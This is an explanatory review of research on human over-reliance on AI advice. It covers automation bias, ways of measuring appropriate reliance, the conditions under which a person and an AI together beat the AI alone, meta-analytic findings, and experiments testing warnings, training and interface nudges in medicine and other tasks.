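# Keeping people engaged with AI advice: training and interface methods against over-reliance, and whether they work

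## What is over-reliance on AI advice, and how is it measured?

Over-reliance on AI advice means accepting the advice when it is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, studied the problem long before today's AI, first in aircraft cockpits and later with software that advises doctors. It matters more now because AI systems suggest diagnoses, rank job applicants and answer questions for anyone with a phone. In many of these settings a person makes the final decision, partly to catch the system's mistakes. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, notes that European data protection law and the EU's AI Act both call for this kind of human oversight. A person who accepts whatever the system suggests isn't providing that oversight, so researchers have tried many remedies, from a lesson on the AI's weaknesses to an interface that hides its answer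 until the person has given their own.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and to discount the evidence against it. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, published in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a case. A nurse fetching a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet noticed that the cabinet's screen did not match the patient's medication record, but went with the screen. The patient got 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of 300 mg of Dilantin, a seizure drug, and by the next morning had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. This counts as bias rather than a lack of information because the nurse had seen the conflicting record.

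Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice in a particular case, as when a student copies a chatbot's wrong date into an essay. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when a driver ignores a satnav's detour and gets stuck in traffic. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so the same driver would take that detour but refuse one that leads over a closed bridge.

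A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, such as turning the wrong way into a one-way street because the route on the screen goes there. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, such as sending a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spellchecker didn't underline it and the writer didn't reread it. Complacency is checking the automation less often than its reliability warrants. A driver who stops glancing over his shoulder because the blind-spot light has always worked is complacent, even if he goes years without an accident.

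### From the cockpit to the clinic

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in research on pilots and automated cockpits. They described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the same decade, Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* called over-reliance "misuse" and argued that it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

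Researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a common explanation based on attention. They read the experiments as showing that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues linked automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. They looked for both at the first failure after a long run of correct operation.

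In their review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) applied the idea to clinical decision support, the software that gives doctors alerts and recommendations. They wrote that most research showed better overall performance with such software, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* raised the same concern about machine learning. A model that has been reliable may still make confident predictions about a patient unlike those in its training data, and by then a busy clinician may have stopped considering alternatives.

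*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people over-rely on software even when their attention isn't divided between tasks. In the study, 120 medical students each prescribed for nine fictional patients, and each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts in a third of the scenarios, flagged the dangerous medicine in another third, and in the rest missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen.

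Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and incorrect ones raised it to 77.8%. Students left out a safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and 64.3% of scenarios with a false alert. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a significant difference. The participants were students using a mock-up, and one interruption per scenario is mild compared with the disruption on a hospital ward. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that people over-rely only when distracted.

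### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test of 27 radiologists, including both trainees and qualified readers, with widely varying experience. They read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, which helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. This category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

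| Readers | Average experience with mammography | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes and months of experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. On the twelve misleading images, newcomers got two or three right on average, and veterans got five or six. Newcomers also followed the suggested category more than the others did when it was too high. Dratsch and colleagues' bias score for these cases was 4.0 for newcomers, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for veterans.

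The suggestions were right on 28 of the 40 test images, so the "AI" alone would have scored 70%. If the accuracies in the table hold across those 40 images, the newcomers scored about 62% with its help, the middle group 64% and the veterans 71%. Human-AI synergy means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. With five veterans, a one-point lead over the AI is too small to claim synergy. Dratsch and colleagues also ran no condition without the AI, so the radiologists' unaided accuracy is unknown.

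That gap is the most serious limit of the experiment. Some of the twelve images may have been hard to read even without the AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, regards the study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in diagnosis but adds other reservations: the AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the readings, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. It's hard to say whether these conditions raised or lowered the measured bias. Frequent errors ought to make readers suspicious, so rarer errors might mislead more of them. But with no real patients, readers had less reason to check the AI's advice, so they may have accepted it more readily than they would in practice.

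Smaller experiments that do include unaided readings show a similar effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3% unaided. The rate fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the very experienced readers may not be as unaffected as they appear.

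Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors in which ten British breast-screening readers each interpreted 60 examinations. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

### Scoring reliance

The simplest measure counts how often people agree with wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, a radiology resident's answer counted as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. But the resident might have made the same mistake alone. In Lyell and colleagues' study, students missed 77.8% of the dangerous medicines with faulty software and 49.1% with no software, so the faulty software added only about 29 percentage points.

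Researchers can measure whether advice influenced people by recording their answers before and after they see it. When the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, researchers can calculate how often the person switched. When the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, they can calculate how often the person kept their answer. They exclude cases where the person and the AI already agreed, because those cases don't show whether the advice had any influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them had participants decide in more than one step.

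The two-answer design may understate how much people rely on advice that is on the screen from the start, because committing to an answer first is itself a remedy for over-reliance. The design also doesn't show why people change their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for changing their category after seeing AI output. Some said that the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, others that they trusted the AI over themselves, and neither reason clearly predominated. Residents who looked at the image again and found something there were using the AI as a second reader is meant to be used.

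For judging a remedy, the most useful figures are accuracy when the AI is right and accuracy when the AI is wrong, kept apart. Write *R* for the first, *W* for the second and *p* for the share of cases on which the AI is right. The assisted person's overall accuracy is then

*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a remedy that raises *W* by nine points gains nothing overall if it also lowers *R* by one point. If the AI is right 70% of the time, as in the mammography experiment, the same gain would offset a loss of almost four points. An experiment with an artificially error-prone AI therefore makes any method that increases suspicion look better than it would with a more accurate AI, yet many experiments need such an AI to observe enough errors. A study that reports only *W*, or only the fall in over-reliance, omits any loss in *R*.

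Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than measuring how much they rely on it, and Raees and Papangelis say that research on AI-assisted decisions has mostly taken this approach. But trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what a person does on a given case. A clinician may have to work with a system she distrusts, or may trust one because it tends to agree with her. Even an accurate rating of the system as a whole can't show whether the person distinguished its good advice from its bad.

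The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography study put the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 on a ten-point scale and their own skill at 2, as Diagnostic Imaging reports. The suggestions had been right on 38 of 50 images. Confidence in one's own decision does no better as a stand-in. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a preprint, had 21 clinicians judge case files with and without software that suggests an autism diagnosis. When the software was wrong, those still in training got 0% of cases right, against 68.75% when it was correct, yet the clinicians' confidence was high either way. (The 0% is less dramatic than it looks: the reported percentages imply that it comes from four decisions.)

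### Agreement and bias

Following wrong advice is an error, but perhaps not an unreasonable one. If an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a person alone is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. A person with no further clue about which seven are the exceptions does best by deferring every time. That person scores 90% overall but 0% on the cases where the AI is wrong, so *W* alone cannot distinguish sensible deference from total gullibility.

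This complicates the mammography result. The newcomers had about five months' experience and had just watched the system get ten out of ten, so they had some reason to defer to it. The evidence of bias is stronger for the veterans, who presumably could read much of the evidence themselves. It is stronger still in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, where the students had easy access to a reliable reference and had been told to believe it over the alerts. Strictly, people show automation bias only when they neglect contrary evidence that they had or could easily have got. Some studies, including *Check the box!*, therefore measure how thoroughly people verify the advice as well as what they decide.

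It is also unclear whether people over-rely on AI advice because it comes from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If this result holds up, part of what is called automation bias is how people ordinarily take advice when they are unsure, and remedies that make people suspicious of AI in particular may be slightly misdirected.

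### When the remedies act

The most useful way to group methods for preventing over-reliance is by when they act. Instruction about an AI's limits and practice on cases where it fails both come before use. Dratsch, quoted in the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, suggested teaching users how the system reasons. This kind of training changes what people expect of the AI in general. If it only lowers their expectations, they will probably reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, so the training also has to help them tell which cases to doubt.

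Other methods act at the moment of decision. Cognitive forcing adds a step to the task, such as a compulsory pause, to make the person think before accepting advice. An interface can also require the person to judge first, or withhold the AI's suggestion altogether. Dratsch's proposal to display the AI's confidence in each output also acts at this point, but it gives the person information rather than just time. Most of these methods assume that people would notice an error if they looked. Lyell and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which some people opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, which makes the assumption doubtful for such people. The extra step also takes time on every case, including the large majority where a good AI is right.

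Outcome feedback tells the person the correct answer after the case. Pascal Baltzer, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna who wrote the editorial accompanying the mammography study, recommended continuous feedback and performance benchmarking along with training, according to Diagnostic Imaging. In principle, feedback can teach people how often the AI fails and on what kinds of cases. But someone has to know the correct answer soon enough for the feedback to help, and in breast screening a missed cancer may not be discovered until long after the radiologist has forgotten the image.

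## What must a person add for the team to beat the AI alone?

A person who reviews an AI's answers can correct errors but can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. The team does better than the AI alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. How hard that is depends largely on how accurate the AI is.

In the previous section's formula, *p* is the AI's own accuracy, and *R* and *W* are the assisted person's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. The team therefore beats the AI when

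*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W* > *p*.

Solving for *W* gives

*W* > *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *R*).

The ratio *p* / (1 − *p*) is the number of correct answers the AI gives for every wrong one, and 1 − *R* is the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. Suppose the person spoils only 5% of them, so that *R* is 95%:

| AI's accuracy | Correct answers per error | Share of the AI's errors the person must correct |
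|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | more than 15% |
| 90% | 9 | more than 45% |
| 98% | 49 | more than 245%, which is impossible |

In 1,000 cases, the 98%-accurate AI makes 20 errors. A person who wrongly overrides 5% of its 980 correct answers adds 49 errors, so even if they corrected all 20 of the AI's errors, the team would get 29 fewer cases right than the AI alone. A person who corrects half of the AI's errors must wrongly override fewer than ten correct answers, or about 1% of them, for the team to beat the AI alone.

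So the better the AI, the more the team's result depends on the person leaving its correct answers alone. People may do this more as they learn that the AI is usually right, which would raise *R*, but they would also accept more of its errors.

In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time. To beat it, experienced radiologists had to correctly read about 41% of the images it got wrong, and they narrowly did. Inexperienced radiologists needed to correctly read about 47% of those images but managed less than half that share. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the experienced radiologists had still misread the same share of the images it got right, they would have done worse than the AI even if they had caught all its errors.

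*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) states a similar condition as a theorem. Synergy can emerge only when disagreements are resolved in favour of whichever party is right. This requires the person to recognise real "broken leg" cases, in which the algorithm lacks a decisive fact, more often than they invent exceptions. For example, a formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

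A small fall in *R* can cancel a much larger rise in *W*, so a method can reduce over-reliance without changing total accuracy. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right on 90% of them. People using it are right on 97% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, or 90.3% overall. A compulsory pause then makes them more sceptical, so they are right on 48% of the questions the AI gets wrong but only 95% of those it gets right. Over-reliance falls from 70% to 52%, but total accuracy is still 90.3%.

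### Synergy and augmentation

If the same people scored 75% without the AI, many studies would count both versions as a success. Augmentation means only that people do better with the AI than without it, whereas synergy requires the team to beat the AI alone as well. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that augmentation is easy when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person can simply follow its advice every time. But then it is unclear why the person is needed, except for legal and ethical reasons.

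Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that produced both outcomes. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

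On hotel reviews, the result was augmentation without synergy. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the team scored four points below the AI alone because people changed more of its right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. On bird images, the team was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. The AI got 27% of the images wrong, so for the team to reach 90% accuracy, people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, and more if they made any of its right answers wrong.

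Whether to compare the team with the person alone or with the AI alone depends on what the alternative is. If the law requires a human decision, the alternative is a doctor working without AI, so the AI is worth having when it improves the doctor's decisions. But when an organisation could let the software decide, a team that does worse than the software is hard to justify on accuracy.

### What 106 experiments found

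In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, many of which had several conditions. In July 2023 they searched three databases for studies published between 1 January 2020 and 30 June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met their criteria, the most important of which was that a paper had to report the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

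Each effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores typically vary from person to person), with a small correction for sample size. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers can use *g* to combine results from tasks scored in different units, but it doesn't translate into a fixed number of extra correct answers.

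| Comparison | Effect sizes | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

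On average, the experiments show augmentation but not synergy. If scores had a standard deviation of ten points, teams would score about six points higher than people alone, but about two points lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. The six-point gain may be slightly too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a gain over people alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

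Results also vary a lot around the average. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effects (44.4%) were positive, meaning the team beat both the person and the AI working alone, although many of those leads may be too small to distinguish from chance.

Teams of people and AI did worse on decision tasks, where people choose between options or give a number, than on creation tasks, where they write or make something. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can take over while the person supplies the ideas. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, so this is weak evidence that a person and an AI write better together than either would alone.

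The largest contrast was between tasks where the AI was stronger and tasks where the person was. Thomas Malone, a co-author of the meta-analysis, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That's plausible for the bird task. But the threshold would produce some of the contrast even if everyone were equally good at judging when to trust the AI, because a stronger AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that a person could wrongly change. The meta-analysis can't separate these explanations, since the tasks differed in many other ways.

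Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence level, made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the result is mainly about advice and provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

### Objections to the result

Many of the AI systems in these experiments are now old, and the yearly averages suggest that their age matters. Average synergy was −0.56 in studies from 2020, −0.47 in 2021, +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction for 2022 and 2023.

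The trend doesn't seem to have continued. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis by the same group, estimates the gain over people alone at +0.53, across 1,955 effect sizes. Only 171 effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone, and for those the team fell short of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35. The confidence interval (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps with the earlier one, so this doesn't show that teams have got worse. But it is now hard to attribute the 2024 result to outdated AI, and the threshold is a reason to expect that better AI will make synergy harder to achieve.

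Another complaint is that many participants were crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, who may have little knowledge of the subject or interest in it. The experiments also included doctors and students, and participant type made no significant difference to synergy. This is only modestly reassuring, because the person's skill relative to the AI's on the task is what matters, and a label such as "expert" is a crude measure of it.

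The sessions were also short. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that the typical study had a single session, a median of 30 trials, no practice and no outcome feedback. This leaves people little chance to learn when the AI fails. The meta-analysis therefore measures how people do with an unfamiliar AI. A radiologist who has used the same system for two years might do better, or might have stopped checking it.

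The objection that seems hardest to answer is that institutions keep people involved to catch rare, serious errors, which average accuracy doesn't capture. A reviewer of an early version of the paper raised it in comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, and added that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that rare errors matter and suggested measures that weight each kind of error by how serious it is.

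If an uncaught AI error does *k* times as much harm as a spoiled correct answer, the person needs to correct only 1/*k* as many errors for the team to do less harm than the AI alone. With the 98%-accurate AI and *k* = 10, the required correction rate falls from an impossible 245% to 24.5%. This would justify keeping a person who lowers average accuracy, provided that the person catches the harmful errors. An experiment that reports only average accuracy can't show whether they do.

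### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

People and AI systems often fail on the same cases. A blurred X-ray is hard for both to read, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that both may rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions.

Overlap between the person's errors and the AI's limits what the person can add. Suppose an AI is right on 90 cases in 100 and a person alone on 80. If their errors are independent, the person is right on eight of the ten cases the AI gets wrong, and someone who chose the correct answer whenever either had it would score 98%. If, with the same accuracies, the person's 20 errors include all ten of the AI's, that chooser would score 90%, and the person would add nothing.

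Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people and an AI model were wrong on the same items. They used 3,957 items, mostly tasks that arise in overseeing AI, such as checking facts and spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour. They recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer from three people on each item. Without assistance, these groups scored 62.5%, and the AI model Sonnet scored 65.3%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either the group or Sonnet had it would have scored 78.0%, so both were wrong on 22% of items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 13%.

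People were still a better second opinion than another AI. People and models scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 means two parties' errors are unrelated and 1 means they coincide, while Sonnet and a second model, Gemini, scored 0.60.

Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave people three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. In the table, Gemini's own score, the accuracies when the AI was right, and the last row are calculated from the published figures.

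| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| People alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with assistance | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct when the AI was right, without and with assistance | 76%, 84% | 78%, 89% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, without and with assistance | 36.7%, 20.6% | 36.2%, 21.8% |
| Needed on the AI's errors to match the AI | 31% | 19% |

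Overall accuracy barely changed, but people's answers became more like the AI's. The people using Gemini's method passed the threshold and beat Gemini by about one point, which is too small a difference to support a strong conclusion. Those using Sonnet's method did not reach the threshold. If they had made the same gain on the questions Sonnet got right and had still correctly answered 36.7% of the questions it got wrong, they would have scored about 67%, two points above Sonnet.

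Some of the lost corrections were the kind the reviewer wanted people to make. On detailed plans that would have made an AI agent act unsafely, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's method and 84.9% with Gemini's, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They also scored each model on answers it gave separately, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw.

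Assistance doesn't always have this cost. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which people saw an AI's two leading answers on 122 items where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right. It also rose by 5.3 points on items the AI got wrong, but that gain was not statistically significant, so it isn't clear that the assistance helped with the AI's errors.

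Theoretical models lead to a similar conclusion. In the model described in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the team's error rate on each type of case lies between the person's and the AI's, so the team can beat both only if each is better at some type of case. Suppose an AI misreads 5% of ordinary scans and 40% of scans showing an implant, and a radiologist misreads 20% of both. If the two types are equally common, the AI's overall error rate is 22.5% and the radiologist's is 20%. Having the AI read the ordinary scans and the radiologist read the implant scans would cut the rate to 12.5%. If the radiologist instead misread 45% of the implant scans, the AI would be better at both types, and no division of the work would beat the AI alone.

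*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that people may treat an AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both have the same information. In its model, the more their information overlaps, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Outside that range, a weak AI misleads the person more than it informs them, and a very strong AI does better without the person.

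Combining separate judgements by a rule has the same limit, although it can help when people do better than the AI on cases where its confidence is low, as they did in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Methods that only make people think harder about advice rely mostly on what those people already know. At best, such a method might have kept Shi and colleagues' participants near their unaided accuracy of 36.7% on the cases Sonnet got wrong. To do much better, they would have needed new information, for example from checking a source or running a test.

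## Does teaching people about AI's limits stop them following its errors?

The cheapest way to reduce over-reliance is to tell people about the AI's mistakes before they use it. Without changing the AI, an employer can run a course on AI, print a warning under a chatbot's answers, require staff to check everything, or tell them they will be held responsible for the result.

Teaching people about AI's limits only stops them following an error if they remember the lesson halfway through a busy shift, suspect the right case, and can find the correct answer. A general warning that the system can be wrong applies equally to every case, so it doesn't help people identify the cases where it is wrong.

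### Warnings and orders to check

Some of the most direct evidence on plain instructions is old and comes from a simulated cockpit. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right.

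Students with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, whereas students without the aid missed 0.18 of them. Overall, students working alone handled 83.7% of events correctly and students with the aid handled 88.7% correctly, while the aid itself was right on 88%. Based on these averages, the assisted students were right about 94% of the time when the aid was right and 47% when it was wrong.

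On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They followed its errors even though they underestimated its reliability, so a course that lowered their estimate further would have made it less accurate.

In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the task alone or in pairs and gave each crew one of three briefings. All the crews knew that the aid was imperfect.

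| What the students heard about checking | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check it | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check it, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 | 43% |

Ordering students to check the aid's instructions made no statistically significant difference on its own. Students who were also told about commission and omission errors, and how to avoid them, followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, but this had no effect. Adding a second crew member didn't help either.

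None of the briefings reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This makes sense because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, but nothing alerts them when the aid misses an event. To catch omissions, the students would have had to watch the gauges the whole time, which the aid was supposed to do for them.

The experiment is good evidence that teaching people about automation bias can reduce it, since the groups did the same task with different briefings. But students who had heard the full explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, in a short session where the correct answer was on the same screen. Checking can be harder in practice, as when a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis may have to order a scan. Skitka doesn't report whether the explanation made students ignore more of the aid's correct instructions, so the explanation's net effect on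 accuracy is unknown.

The modern equivalent of the "Verify" label is the disclaimer under a chatbot's answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people online. Each answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars from photographs. They first answered alone, then saw advice from the chatbot model GPT-4o and answered again. For a quarter of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the system might lack information about their problem.

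On the logic questions, Bo and colleagues gave right and wrong advice equally often. When wrong advice differed from the participant's own answer, people rejected it 44% of the time without the disclaimer and 56% with it. When the advice was right, they took it 66% of the time without the disclaimer and 71% with it. The study's combined measure of appropriate reliance improved significantly on these questions (*p* = 0.04), but not on the estimates. This is fairly weak evidence that the disclaimer helps, because the study tested three interventions on two tasks.

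Accuracy on the logic questions didn't change significantly. Participants scored 36.0% alone and, across all versions of the experiment, 46.1% with advice that was designed to be right 50% of the time. Because participants got so few questions right on their own, those who rejected wrong advice often kept a different wrong answer. They also had little chance to follow the disclaimer, because the researchers had told them not to consult outside sources, so they could only rethink their answers.

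### Twenty hours of training

A course can explain how an AI fails in more detail than a one-line warning can. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the models' output critically.

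Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual medical sources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on a rubric covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

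Those averages cover all six cases, but only three had faulty advice. If the cases were equally hard and the two groups did equally well on those with error-free advice, physicians got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group read it, according to NEJM Clinician. The errors presumably did more harm among those who read them than the averages suggest.

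So these physicians were still susceptible to the AI's errors after 20 hours of training. The trial could not measure how much the training helped, because every participant had taken a course. It required at least ten hours of instruction on a large language model for entry, according to its registry entry, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*. There were only two groups in the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, and both had AI.

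The published result is equally consistent with the training having helped and with it having had no effect. If untrained physicians would have scored 84.9% with clean recommendations but 60% with the faulty ones, the training prevented about half of the drop in scores. If they would have scored 73% with the faulty ones, it prevented none of the drop.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so even the physicians given planted errors may have done better than they would have alone, since they received good advice on half of their cases. The trial measures how much worse trained physicians do with faulty advice than with sound advice.

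In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, and argued that the goal should be calibration, meaning that people trust advice as much as its reliability warrants. The first point seems right. Physicians might have done just as badly with a wrong suggestion from a senior colleague or a textbook, which Qazi and colleagues did not test. The experiment Sánchez describes supports this point, since the same wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

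Even if the cause is an ordinary human tendency to take advice, the result is still worrying for a hospital that relies on physicians to catch the AI's errors, because they miss many of them. Calibration is also harder to teach than it sounds. A physician who correctly believes that the AI is right in 90% of cases is well calibrated overall, but still doesn't know which cases it has got wrong. Qazi's team followed up with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians who already had AI training.

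### Comparing trained and untrained doctors

An earlier trial by the same team did include physicians working without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians trained to use large language models completed up to six cases. Those who could consult GPT-4o scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. According to the abstract, this gain of 28.8 percentage points underscores a "critical need for AI education".

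The natural comparison is a trial in which physicians had access to a model but took no such course. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4, an older model, but none received training in prompting it. The group with access scored only two points higher, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8.

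| | Goh and colleagues | Trial of trained physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50, United States | 58, Pakistan |
| Training on the model as part of the study | None | Yes, for both groups |
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 42.6% |
| AI alone | 92% | about 83% |
| Physicians with AI | 76% | 71.4% |

The American figures are medians and the Pakistani ones are means. The model's 83% is the assisted physicians' score plus its 11.5-point lead over them. In both trials the model alone outscored the physicians using it, so neither found synergy.

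Access to the model raised physicians' scores by two points in the American trial and by almost 30 in the Pakistani one, where physicians had been trained. Adjusted for the different starting points, access closed about 11% of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI in the first trial and about 71% in the second. We can't attribute the difference to training alone, because the trials also differed in country, model, time limit and period, and any of these could matter. Physicians who score 43% alone also have more reason to take an AI's advice than physicians who score 74%, whether or not they have been trained.

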